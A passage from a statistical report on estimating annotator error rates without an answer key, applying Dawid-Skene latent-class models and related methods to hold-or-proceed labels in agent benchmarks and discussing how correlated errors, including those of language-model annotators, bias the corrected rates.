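All three are consistent with the same reported rates of 10% and 20% and the same number of wrong labels.

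## Estimating annotator error without an answer key

If nobody can supply correct answers, even for a sample of cases, an evaluator can still estimate each annotator's error rates from how the annotators agree and disagree. If two annotators usually give the same label and a third often differs from both, the third probably makes more mistakes. Statisticians turned this reasoning into a method around 1980. An evaluator can use it to estimate the mislabelled shares a and b, then correct the agent's rates. The method assumes conditional independence, this time between the annotators, so its estimates can be badly wrong if the annotators overlook the same dangers.

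### The latent-class model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied how often doctors made mistakes when compiling patient records. Several doctors took the same patient's history, their answers sometimes differed, and the true answer was unavailable. Dawid and Skene therefore used a latent-class model, which treats the true answer as an unobserved ("latent") quantity.

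For hold-or-proceed labels, the model's unknowns are the share p of cases in which holding is right and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity (Se_A and Sp_A for annotator A).

Suppose A says "hold" on a case while B and C say "proceed". This can happen in two ways. Either holding is right and B and C are both wrong, or proceeding is right and only A is wrong. The probability of the pattern is the sum of the two:

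P(A hold, B proceed, C proceed) = p × Se_A × (1 − Se_B) × (1 − Se_C) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_A) × Sp_B × Sp_C

Multiplying the annotators' probabilities within each term is where the model uses conditional independence. The likelihood is the product of these pattern probabilities over all the cases. With x = 1 for "hold" and x = 0 for "proceed", it is:

L = ∏ over cases [ p × ∏ over annotators Se^x (1 − Se)^(1−x) + (1 − p) × ∏ over annotators (1 − Sp)^x Sp^(1−x) ]

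The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of p and the annotators' error rates that maximize L, the probability of the observed labels under the model. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, gives the same likelihood for any number of categories and includes code to fit the model.

The probability that holding is right in a particular case is the first term divided by the sum of both terms. This can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example that is easily adapted to agents. Holding is right in 20% of cases. Two annotators say "hold", but they are not very reliable, with sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.65 and specificities of 0.60 and 0.70. The third says "proceed" and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The first term is 0.2 × 0.75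 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975, and the second is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability that holding is right is only 11%, despite the two votes for it.

An annotator with a strong bias can still be informative. If someone says "hold" far too often, their "proceed" is good evidence that the action is fine, although their "hold" is weak evidence that it isn't. An annotator who says "hold" equally often whatever the right answer is adds no information, and Passonneau and Carpenter show that such labels cancel out of the calculation.

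### The label patterns in DelegationBench

DelegationBench is a convenient test of the method because three people labelled all 156 scenarios. Pochampally did not fit a latent-class model, so the estimates below are this report's own, derived from the paper's published counts.

With three annotators and two labels, each scenario has one of eight vote patterns. Pochampally's paper doesn't list the count for each pattern, but its other figures determine the counts. Annotators A, B and C said "act" on 73, 61 and 76 scenarios. A and B agreed on whether to act in 78.21% of scenarios, or 122. They both said "act" in (122 + 73 + 61 − 156)/2, or 50, of these. The same calculation gives 59 for A and C, and 48 for B and C. These counts add up to 157, which includes each scenario with exactly two "act" votes once and each scenario with three "act" votes three times. Since 69 scenarios had at least two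 "act" votes, (157 − 69)/2, or 44, had three. Subtraction gives the counts for the other patterns.

| A | B | C | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | 44 |
| Proceed | Proceed | Hold | 6 |
| Proceed | Hold | Proceed | 15 |
| Hold | Proceed | Proceed | 4 |
| Proceed | Hold | Hold | 8 |
| Hold | Proceed | Hold | 7 |
| Hold | Hold | Proceed | 13 |
| Hold | Hold | Hold | 59 |

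The majority label is "proceed" in the first four rows (69 scenarios) and "hold" in the last four (87).

### The algorithm step by step

If the right answers were available, estimating the annotators' error rates would be simple counting. If the error rates were available, the formula above would give the probability of each answer. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two:

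1. Take the majority label of each case as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate p and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity as if the current guesses were right.
3. Use those estimates to recompute the probability that holding is right in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each case partly as "hold" and partly as "proceed" according to its probability, until the estimates stop changing.

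On DelegationBench, the first guess treats "hold" as the correct answer in 87 scenarios. Annotator A said "hold" on 79 of them, so the first estimate of A's sensitivity is 79/87, or 90.8%. A also said "proceed" on 65 of the 69 scenarios with a "proceed" majority, so the first estimate of A's specificity is 94.2%.

Step 3 revises the guesses. A alone said "hold" on four scenarios. For each of these, the first estimates give a term of 0.558 × 0.908 × 0.080 × 0.149, or 0.0061, for holding and 0.442 × 0.058 × 0.783 × 0.913, or 0.0183, for proceeding, so the probability that holding is right is 25%. In the next round, each scenario counts as a quarter of a hold case and three quarters of a proceed case. This slightly lowers the estimated sensitivity of B and C, because both said "proceed" on these scenarios. The probability rises to 30% in the second round and eventually to 35%.

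| | First round | Second round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding is right in | 55.8% | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| A: sensitivity / specificity | 90.8% / 94.2% | 90.1% / 93.7% | 90.3% / 94.4% |
| B: sensitivity / specificity | 92.0% / 78.3% | 90.4% / 76.6% | 89.8% / 76.2% |
| C: sensitivity / specificity | 85.1% / 91.3% | 83.5% / 89.7% | 82.9% / 89.3% |

The first round generally underestimates annotators' error rates, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority that serves as the answer key. Later rounds remove most of this bias.

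Each round of the algorithm raises the likelihood or leaves it the same, but Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that it is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Dawid and Skene therefore overstate slightly when they call it a "slow but sure" way to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates. An evaluator should run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Free software makes this easy; Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents one implementation.

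### Why two annotators are not enough

Suppose annotator C had not taken part. A and B both said "hold" on 72 scenarios and both said "proceed" on 50. They disagreed on the other 34: A alone said "hold" on 11, and B alone on 23. If A is always right, B misses 11 of 83 harms (13%) and wrongly holds on 23 of 73 permitted actions (32%). If B is always right, A misses 23 of 95 harms (24%) and wrongly holds on 11 of 61 permitted actions (18%). Both explanations fit the data perfectly, as do many others in which both annotators make mistakes.

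Annotator C agrees with A on 22 of the 34 scenarios where A and B disagree, and with B on the other 12. This is why B has the lowest estimated accuracy of the three.

Two annotators choosing between two labels can produce four patterns. The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so the data contain only three free numbers, too few to determine the model's five unknowns: p, two sensitivities and two specificities. With three annotators, there are eight patterns, which give seven free numbers, and the model has seven unknowns.

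Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to manage with two. Their idea was to use the same two tests in two populations with different shares of sick people. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, the second one adds three free numbers but only one unknown, its own share of sick people. With R raters and S populations there are 2R + S unknowns and (2^R − 1) × S free numbers:

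| Annotators | Populations | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two tests disagreed on 13 of 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, and on 68 of 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. From the test results alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases, and that the Tine test missed 3.1%.

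They could check the last two figures because the sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%. The close agreement is somewhat surprising, because Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests are much more alike. The check doesn't cover false positives.

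An agent benchmark could provide two populations, for example by drawing some cases from incident reports and the rest from routine logs. Two annotators would then be enough, provided each was equally accurate on both kinds of case, which is doubtful if harms are easier to recognise in incident reports. The share of cases where holding is right must also differ between the populations. If it is the same, the second population adds no new information, and infinitely many solutions remain.

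Known answers or prior knowledge can also make up for a missing annotator. For pairs of automatic classifiers, Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, describes using either two unlabeled datasets or a single dataset with good prior information about the classifiers or about how common each class is. If experts have checked some of the cases, the evaluator can hold their answers constant in every round of the EM algorithm and let the other probabilities vary.

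Using known answers only as a starting point is less safe. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two language models label about 35,000 code comments by the kind of task AI had helped with, then combined the labels using Dawid and Skene's method. The models disagreed on 11,781 comments. With seven possible labels, two raters provide only 48 independent label-pair frequencies for estimating 90 unknowns. The researchers took their starting values from 400 comments that people had labelled, and added a mild prior in favour of accurate raters. Neither step adds much information compared with 35,000 comments, so the result probably depends heavily on where the algorithm started. Bug fixing makes up 5.2% of the 500 comments that people labelled but only 1.4% of the final dataset. This gap is much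 too large for chance and suggests that the combined labels miss many bug-fixing comments.

### What counting cannot settle

Having as many free numbers as unknowns is necessary for a single solution but does not guarantee one. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) examines when a solution exists and is unique. With three conditionally independent annotators and two possible answers, the data determine all the unknowns up to "label swapping", except in special cases, such as when an annotator's labels have no connection with the right answer.

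Swapping the labels turns any solution into another that fits the data equally well. In DelegationBench, the final estimates are that holding is right in 56% of scenarios and that all three annotators are fairly accurate. In the swapped solution, holding is right in only 44% of scenarios and all three annotators are nearly always wrong, with A saying "hold" in 6% of the cases where holding is right and in 90% of the cases where it isn't. Choosing between the two requires an assumption from outside the data. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the raters are better than chance, which is easy to accept for annotators who have read the instructions. If it holds, starting the EM algorithm from majority votes usually leads to the sensible solution.

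Three annotators also leave no spare data for testing the model. Seven unknowns can usually fit seven free numbers exactly, whether or not the annotators' errors are independent, so a perfect fit is no evidence of independence. A fourth annotator would add eight free numbers and only two unknowns, leaving six numbers to check the patterns the model predicts.

### An exact solution for three annotators

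Labels from three annotators provide exactly as many independent quantities as there are unknowns, so an evaluator can solve for the unknowns directly instead of running the algorithm. Jaffe and colleagues show how to do this for three or more annotators, using averages, covariances and one further quantity.

Let each annotator's discrimination be J = Se + Sp − 1, as for an agent. If annotators' errors are independent, the only reason two annotators' labels are correlated is that both respond to the right answer. The covariance between A's and B's labels, meaning how much more often both say "hold" than they would if their labels were unrelated, is therefore:

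c_AB = p(1 − p) × J_A × J_B

In DelegationBench, annotator A labeled 83 scenarios "hold" (53.2%), B labeled 95 (60.9%) and C labeled 80 (51.3%). A and B both chose "hold" on 72 (46.2%). If their labels were independent, the expected share would be 53.2% × 60.9%, or 32.4%. The difference is their covariance, c_AB = 0.1375. The covariance is 0.1502 for A and C, and 0.1172 for B and C.

Three covariances cannot determine four unknowns (p and three values of J). The missing piece is the third central moment. For each scenario, take each annotator's label (1 for "hold", 0 for "proceed"), subtract that annotator's average, and multiply the three differences. The average of these products over all scenarios is T, and under the model it equals:

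T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J_A × J_B × J_C

T is zero if holding is right in exactly half the cases. If the annotators are better than chance, T is negative when holding is right in more than half the cases. In DelegationBench, T is −0.01232.

Squaring T and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (c_AB × c_AC × c_BC) = (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)]

The left side is 0.0627. Because (1 − 2p)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), it follows that p(1 − p) = 1/(4 + 0.0627), or 0.2461, so p is either 0.438 or 0.562. T is negative, so p is 0.562.

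The covariances now give each annotator's discrimination. For A:

J_A = √[c_AB × c_AC / (c_BC × p(1 − p))] = 0.846

The same formula with the letters exchanged gives 0.660 for B and 0.721 for C. If s is the share of scenarios on which an annotator says "hold", then:

Se = s + (1 − p)J

Sp = 1 − s + pJ

Annotator A's sensitivity is 0.532 + 0.438 × 0.846 ≈ 0.90, and A's specificity is 0.468 + 0.562 × 0.846 ≈ 0.94. Sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.76 for annotator B, and 0.83 and 0.89 for annotator C. The EM algorithm approaches these values.

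Small or unlucky samples can produce impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 1 or the square root of a negative number. When this happens with their own formulas, Hui and Walter recommend searching numerically for the best values between 0 and 1, and the same advice applies here. DelegationBench's estimates are all in range, but T is small and 156 scenarios are too few to estimate it precisely. T mainly affects how the wrong labels divide between the two groups. If T were 0 and everything else stayed the same, holding would be right in half the scenarios, and about 8% of the majority's hold labels and 2% of its proceed labels would be wrong. The actual estimates are 3.3% and 5.2%.

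### From annotator errors to mislabelled shares

Those estimates come from the probability that holding is right under each pattern.

| A, B, C | Scenarios | Probability that holding is right | Expected wrong majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed, proceed, proceed | 44 | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Proceed, proceed, hold | 6 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Proceed, hold, proceed | 15 | 8.8% | 1.31 |
| Hold, proceed, proceed | 4 | 34.6% | 1.38 |
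| Proceed, hold, hold | 8 | 79.4% | 1.65 |
| Hold, proceed, hold | 7 | 95.5% | 0.32 |
| Hold, hold, proceed | 13 | 93.7% | 0.82 |
| Hold, hold, hold | 59 | 99.8% | 0.10 |

The first four rows contain about 3.6 expected errors among 69 proceed labels, so b is 5.2%. The last four contain about 2.9 among 87 hold labels, so a is 3.3%. The majority label is more likely to be right than wrong in every pattern. It is least certain when only annotator A chose "hold", which has a 35% chance of being right.

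The same estimates show what would have happened if Pochampally had relied on a single annotator:

| Source of the labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong hold labels (a) | Wrong proceed labels (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 90.3% | 94.4% | 4.6% | 11.7% |
| Annotator B | 89.8% | 76.2% | 17.1% | 14.7% |
| Annotator C | 82.9% | 89.3% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Majority | 95.9% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

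Scored against B's labels alone, a perfect agent would have appeared to miss 17% of harms and raise false alarms on 15% of permitted actions. The majority vote is more accurate than the best annotator, as expected if the annotators' errors are independent.

The method finds the division of scenarios into two groups that best explains how often the annotators agree. It treats this division as the right answer, so "wrong" in these tables means only that a label doesn't match it. B said "hold" on 95 scenarios, more than either of the others. B may have been careless, or may want agents to ask more often. The estimates count both as error, because a stricter standard that the other annotators don't share produces the same labels as needless holds.

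The method also cannot detect a mistake that all three annotators make. If all three said "act" on one of the scenarios with a missing fact, the method would estimate a 0.3% probability that holding was right, even though the agent plainly ought to ask.

### Correcting the agents' rates

The distortion formulas, M = m + aJ and F = f + bJ, now work in reverse. With J for the agent's discrimination:

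J = (1 − M − F) / (1 − a − b)

m = M − aJ

f = F − bJ

Claude Sonnet 5 has a reported missed-harm rate of 36.5%, a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, and a discrimination of 0.435. Dividing the discrimination by 1 − 0.033 − 0.052 corrects it to 0.475. The corrected missed-harm rate is 36.5% − 0.033 × 47.5% = 34.9%, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 20.0% − 0.052 × 47.5% = 17.5%.

| Agent | Reported M | Corrected m | Reported F | Corrected f |
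|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 18.4% | 29.0% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 53.9% | 19.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 58.2% | 25.8% | 24.9% |

None of the corrections exceeds three percentage points. If the method's assumptions hold, label error explains very little of these agents' poor results.

The mislabelled shares cover all 156 scenarios, counting the seven without a majority response as hold cases, but Pochampally's rates leave those seven out. The paper's agreement figures imply that A alone said "act" on three of them, C alone on one, and nobody on the other three. Removing all seven leaves 80 hold labels, of which about 2.2 are wrong, so a falls to 2.7% while b stays the same. Sonnet 5's corrected rates barely change, to 35.2% and 17.6%.

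Scoring the agent directly against the probabilities instead of using these formulas, for example by counting each of A's four lone holds as 0.35 of a hold case, moves the rates in the wrong direction. Even in a simple version that gives every scenario with the same majority label the same probability, Sonnet 5's missed-harm rate rises to about 38% and its false-alarm rate to about 22%. Weighting by probability is correct only if the agent's choice is unrelated to the right answer once the labels are taken into account. The probabilities are calculated without using the agent's choices, so an agent gets no credit for finding the right answer independently of the labels.

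Another option is to add the agent to the model as a fourth rater and estimate its error rates along with everyone else's. This is reasonable for one agent, but adding all ten language models would be a mistake. They agree with each other more than the students do, so the estimated "right answer" would shift towards the answers they share.

All of these corrections assume that the agent's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, but there is reason to doubt this for Sonnet 5. The estimates imply that Sonnet 5 should miss about 39% of harms when scored against annotator C's labels alone, but the published counts show that it misses at most 28%.

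### Prior information and difficult cases

Maximum likelihood estimates error rates from the labels alone, so its estimates can be unrealistic when there are few labels. If an annotator happens to catch all ten harms in a small benchmark, their estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the model then assigns zero probability of harm to any action they label "proceed". A Bayesian version avoids this by combining the labels with a prior distribution, which describes which error rates are plausible before seeing the data.

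Stan's documentation suggests a mild prior. With two possible labels, it has about the same effect as having already seen each annotator label six cases of each kind, five correctly and one wrongly. In DelegationBench, which has about 88 scenarios where holding is right and 68 where proceeding is right, those six extra labels would directly change each sensitivity and specificity by less than a percentage point. In a benchmark with ten harmful cases, they would make up more than a third of the evidence about sensitivity. An evaluator with so few cases should report the prior and try at least one other. A prior that favours accurate annotators also makes the mirror-image solution very unlikely. If the prior treats every error rate as equally plausible, the most probable values are the same as the EM algorithm's.

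With many annotators, the evaluator can also estimate the prior from the data. This pulls each annotator's estimated error rates towards the group's average, most strongly for annotators who have labelled few cases. This approach helps when many people each label a small part of a benchmark.

A second extension allows some cases to be harder than others. In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.90 has the same 10% chance of missing an obvious disaster as a subtle breach of policy. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities and Difficulties), in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the annotator and the case:

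P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the case is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on a case with β = 1.5 but only 60% of the time on a case with β = 0.2. As β approaches 0, every annotator gets closer to guessing. An annotator with an ability of 0 guesses on every case, and one with a negative ability is wrong more often than right.

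GLAD gives each annotator a single ability, so the chance of a mistake is the same whether holding or proceeding is right. Annotator B's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.76 would become one accuracy of roughly 84%, and the estimates would no longer show B's tendency to hold too often. This loss matters for missed harms and false alarms. An evaluator who wants separate values of a and b needs a model that estimates the two kinds of error separately.

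Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce important features of real rating data. Their Bayesian model adds up to three properties for each case: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good annotators from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. This is more realistic, but three labels per scenario provide very little information about its difficulty. In DelegationBench, the basic model already has seven unknowns, and the labels supply only seven independent numbers to estimate them from. Difficulty estimates would therefore depend mostly on the prior, so a benchmark that needs them should recruit more annotators per case.

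## When latent-class corrections give wrong answers

Suppose that proceeding was fine in 10 of the 59 DelegationBench scenarios where all three annotators said "hold". Perhaps each scenario mentions a payment, and all three annotators missed the line where the user approves it. The vote counts would be the same, so the latent-class model would give the same estimates, including about 3% for a, the share of hold labels that are wrong. The true share would be about 15%, because roughly 13 of the 87 hold labels would be wrong instead of 3.

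The latent-class correction lowers Claude Sonnet 5's reported missed-harm rate from 36.5% to 34.9%. With a = 15%, the same formula gives 28.4%, assuming Sonnet 5 did not share the annotators' mistake. If Sonnet 5 also held on all ten scenarios, its true missed-harm rate would be about 42% and its false-alarm rate about 30%, leaving aside the other label errors. The correction would then have lowered the missed-harm rate when it should have raised it.

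### Why the model cannot see shared errors

If annotators A and B make some of the same mistakes, the covariance of their labels gains two terms:

c_AB = p(1 − p) × J_A × J_B + p × d_hold + (1 − p) × d_proceed

Here d_hold is the covariance that remains among cases where holding is right, and d_proceed is the same quantity for the other cases. Under conditional independence, both are zero. If the annotators share errors, fitting the model inflates J_A and J_B to account for the extra agreement, so annotators who make the same mistakes look more accurate than they are.

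With three annotators, the model has no degrees of freedom left to test its fit, so the version with ten shared errors fits the DelegationBench counts equally well. In that version, holding is right in 50% of scenarios instead of 56%. Specificity falls from 94% to 82% for annotator A, from 76% to 66% for B and from 89% to 78% for C, while the sensitivities drop by only a point or two.

A fourth annotator adds six degrees of freedom for checking the model, but they may not help much with this error. If the newcomer has a sensitivity of 90% and also wrongly votes "hold" on the same ten scenarios, the model treats these as genuine hold cases and predicts about nine "hold" votes from the newcomer, which is close to the actual ten. If the newcomer reads more carefully and votes "proceed" on nearly all ten, the model can fit most of these votes by lowering the newcomer's estimated sensitivity to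 about 80%, which makes the only annotator who was right appear to be the one who overlooks harms.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how often standard checks detect a violation of the independence assumption. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to give the same result in sick patients, and fitted the independence model to 504,000 datasets. The three checks they used flagged a problem in 65% to 74% of the fits, depending on the check. With 500 patients per dataset, the range fell to 42% to 59%, and many agent benchmarks are smaller than that.

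The checks were much worse at locating the problem. They flagged the pair of tests that shared errors only 10% to 12% of the time, and flagged the other two tests, which were independent, 50% to 65% of the time. One simulated setting shows why. All four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so any two should agree on 82% of patients, but shared errors raise the first pair's agreement to 87%. The model nearly matches this by overestimating the accuracy of the first two tests. To compensate, it underestimates the accuracy of the other two and predicts that they agree on only 79% of patients instead of 82%. The misfit therefore appears in the pair that has no shared errors. The checks did find the right pair in some settings where the independent tests were far more accurate than the dependent ones, but an evaluator without an answer key cannot tell whether this is the case.

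The independence model overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because the additional data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true value.

### Evidence from real medical tests

In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) checked the method using results from three hearing tests on 666 subjects. They fitted the independence model to the test results alone, then compared its estimates with a gold-standard measure of hearing impairment.

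| | Latent-class estimate | According to the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Impairments missed, by test | 10% to 24% | 25% to 38% |
| False alarms, by test | 13% to 31% | 36% to 54% |
| Wrong "impaired" majority results (a) | 8% | 46% |
| Wrong "unimpaired" majority results (b) | 8% | 27% |

The last two rows follow from the published counts for each pattern of results. All three tests were positive for 207 subjects. The model assigned each a 99% probability of being impaired, but only 63% were. In an agent benchmark, the same error would mean that more than a third of the unanimous "hold" labels were wrong, even though the model assigned each a 99% probability of being right.

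A perfect new test, scored against the majority of these three, would appear to miss 46% of impairments. Correcting with the model's values of a and b would lower that only to 43%, although the true miss rate is 0%.

These tests were poor, with a discrimination of only 0.21 to 0.27, and careful annotators should do better. But the reason for the failure is general, and with three tests, nobody could have detected it from the votes alone. Pepe and Janes could decisively reject independence only because they had the gold standard. They cautioned strongly against using the method with three tests. In the milder journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from knowledge of how the tests work.

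Gathering more raters often won't reveal how their errors are related. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that if a model assumes the wrong kind of dependence between errors, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With few tests, the usual comparisons of fit may not show which kind is right. The paper's asymptotic results show that this bias can remain even in very large samples.

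In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard simulated six tests, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on 4,000 patients. An unobserved trait made some patients more likely to test positive on every test. One model allowed for this trait. Another, proposed by Albert and Dodd, assumed instead that some patients are so clearly sick or healthy that every test classifies them correctly. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, but the first overestimated the average sensitivity at 94%, even though it was the model that had generated the data, and the second underestimated it at 88%.

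Erosheva and Joutard also applied several models to real results from six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women. Three of the models fit about equally well, but their estimates of the share of infections that one test missed ranged from 24% to 36%. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Hardly any agent benchmark has more than ten annotators per case.

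### The case for using the models anyway

Defenders of latent-class models reply that it is sometimes reasonable to assume independent errors, but this assumption is more plausible for laboratory tests than for annotators. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods, and earlier work by the same group had found none between laboratories using the same method. The paper accepts that positive correlation would make the tests look too accurate, but argues that the model can sometimes tolerate this. Many laboratory errors come from handling separate samples, whereas annotators all read the same scenario, so a misleading sentence can mislead them all.

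A second reply is that the alternatives are also bad. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people. Four resembled blood tests that might share errors, and the fifth resembled a laboratory culture. Treating the culture as perfect biased the results in every scenario and made the other tests' specificity look at least 10% too low. An evaluator does the same when reporting M and F against the majority label as if it were always right. Wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent also biased the estimates. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations.

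These replies justify fitting a latent-class model, but not publishing its estimates as the agent's true error rates. The uncorrected rates also depend on an assumption, which is a worse one. An evaluator can reasonably report both sets of rates, as long as they tell readers that the corrected ones depend on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the votes.

### Language models as annotators

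Evaluators increasingly use language models to label cases, and models often agree with each other more than people do. In SteerBench-Work, Serdar and Mertayak asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to label all 106 scenarios without the answer key. The three models gave the same answer on 95.3% of scenarios, with a kappa of .937, and their majority matched the key on 97.2%. The three human raters had a kappa of .69 and matched the key on 87.7%.

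It is tempting to conclude that the models are the better annotators. But agreement is also what shared errors produce. Consider two panels labelling 100 cases, half of which deserve a hold:

- Three people are each wrong on 10% of cases, independently. Any two agree on 82% of cases, for a kappa of 0.64, and their majority is wrong on about 3%.
- Three models are each wrong on 15 cases, 13 of which are the same for all three. Any two agree on 96% of cases, for a kappa of about 0.92, and their majority is wrong on 13%.

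The models agree more, but their majority vote is wrong more than four times as often. A latent-class model would make the mistake worse because each model disagrees with the other two on only two cases, which would lead to an estimated accuracy of about 98% for each.

SteerBench-Work shows how closely models' answers can coincide. All 30 model conditions chose "hold" on the credit-limit scenario, which is labeled "proceed" in the answer key, and the published totals imply that 28 or 29 of them also chose "hold" on the similar hiring scenario. If each condition disagreed with the key independently at the average rate of 28.1%, the chance of all 30 doing so on a given scenario would be negligible. The key may be wrong about these two scenarios, in which case the models share a correct answer instead of an error. A latent-class model fitted to the models' votes would identify "hold" as the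 correct answer whether or not the key is wrong.

The models' answers also depend on how they are asked. Serdar and Mertayak also tested the three models from the labelling exercise as agents. Given how often the models agreed as annotators, none of them can have differed from the key on more than 8 scenarios in that role, but their most frequent answers as agents differed from it on 12 to 23. The instructions for the two tasks probably account for much of this difference. Serdar and Mertayak sensibly treat the labelling exercise, with its kappa of .937, only as a test of whether other systems can reproduce the labels.

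*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that small choices, such as prompt wording or the choice of model, could shift annotation results by 12 to 85 percentage points. It also cautions that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a study if its errors are related to what the study measures. This could happen in an agent benchmark if the annotating model were closely related to the agent under test and overlooked the same harms, because its labels would then hide the agent's misses.

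Using annotator models from a different developer than the agent's is a sensible precaution, but the credit-limit scenario shows that it does not guarantee independence. Camuffo and colleagues also advise against using language models where experts disagree for substantive reasons, as they do on many decisions about when an agent should ask for permission.

### A check against the agents' own rates

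An evaluator can test an estimate of a without any new labels. Since M = m + aJ and the true missed-harm rate m cannot be negative, independence between the agent's errors and the label errors requires:

a ≤ M / J

The true discrimination J is unknown, but it is at least as large as the reported value, 1 − M − F, as long as the agent and the labels are better than chance. Dividing by the reported value instead of J can therefore only loosen the upper bound, so the bound still holds. The same reasoning gives b ≤ F / J.

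For SteerBench-Work, this again limits *a* to about 1.4%, or less than one hold label. If the human raters were right to reject 13 hold labels, and the models' errors were independent of errors in the key, the models would have proceeded in at least 72% of their decisions on those 13 scenarios, or about 280 of 390. The published totals imply that they proceeded in only 11 of those decisions.

The labelling exercise adds little evidence on whether the raters were wrong or the models share the key's errors. The three models' majority differed from the key on only three scenarios, so it must have agreed with the key on at least 10 of the 13, but these are the same models whose independence is in doubt. Experts who have not seen the key or the models' answers could label the 13 scenarios in perhaps an afternoon, and their labels would be far more informative.

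The check works only when at least one agent has a low missed-harm rate. The lowest rate in DelegationBench is 20.2%, for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and at that rate up to 40% of hold labels could be wrong. The ten imaginary shared errors, with a at 15%, would easily pass the check. If an agent misses none of 50 harms, its underlying reported rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. The evaluator should put 6% into the formula, because using zero would imply that every hold label is right.

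### When there is no single right answer

So far, every case has had a right answer that annotators could get wrong. A latent-class model assumes this too.

In DelegationBench, the model therefore counts annotator B's extra holds as errors, even if B was applying a stricter standard. If that standard were the benchmark's target, the majority would be wrong on 7 of its 87 hold labels (8%) and 15 of its 69 proceed labels (22%). The model's estimates from the same votes are 3% and 5%, and the difference comes only from the choice of target.

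Which answer the model treats as correct can also depend on who takes part. If three of five annotators would let an agent make small purchases without asking, the model will probably treat "proceed" as correct for those purchases and count the other two annotators as too cautious. If someone stricter replaces one of the three, the model will probably treat "hold" as correct on the same cases, even though no annotator on either panel has made a mistake.

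Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead model each annotator separately. A simple model learns from a person's past labels which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead that person to call a text unsafe. Comparing these models can show whether two annotators weigh the same facts differently. The method predicted an annotator's answers with more than 80% accuracy in tests on labels from language models. Oesterling and colleagues caution that vague instructions and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying an instruction can mean choosing between values.

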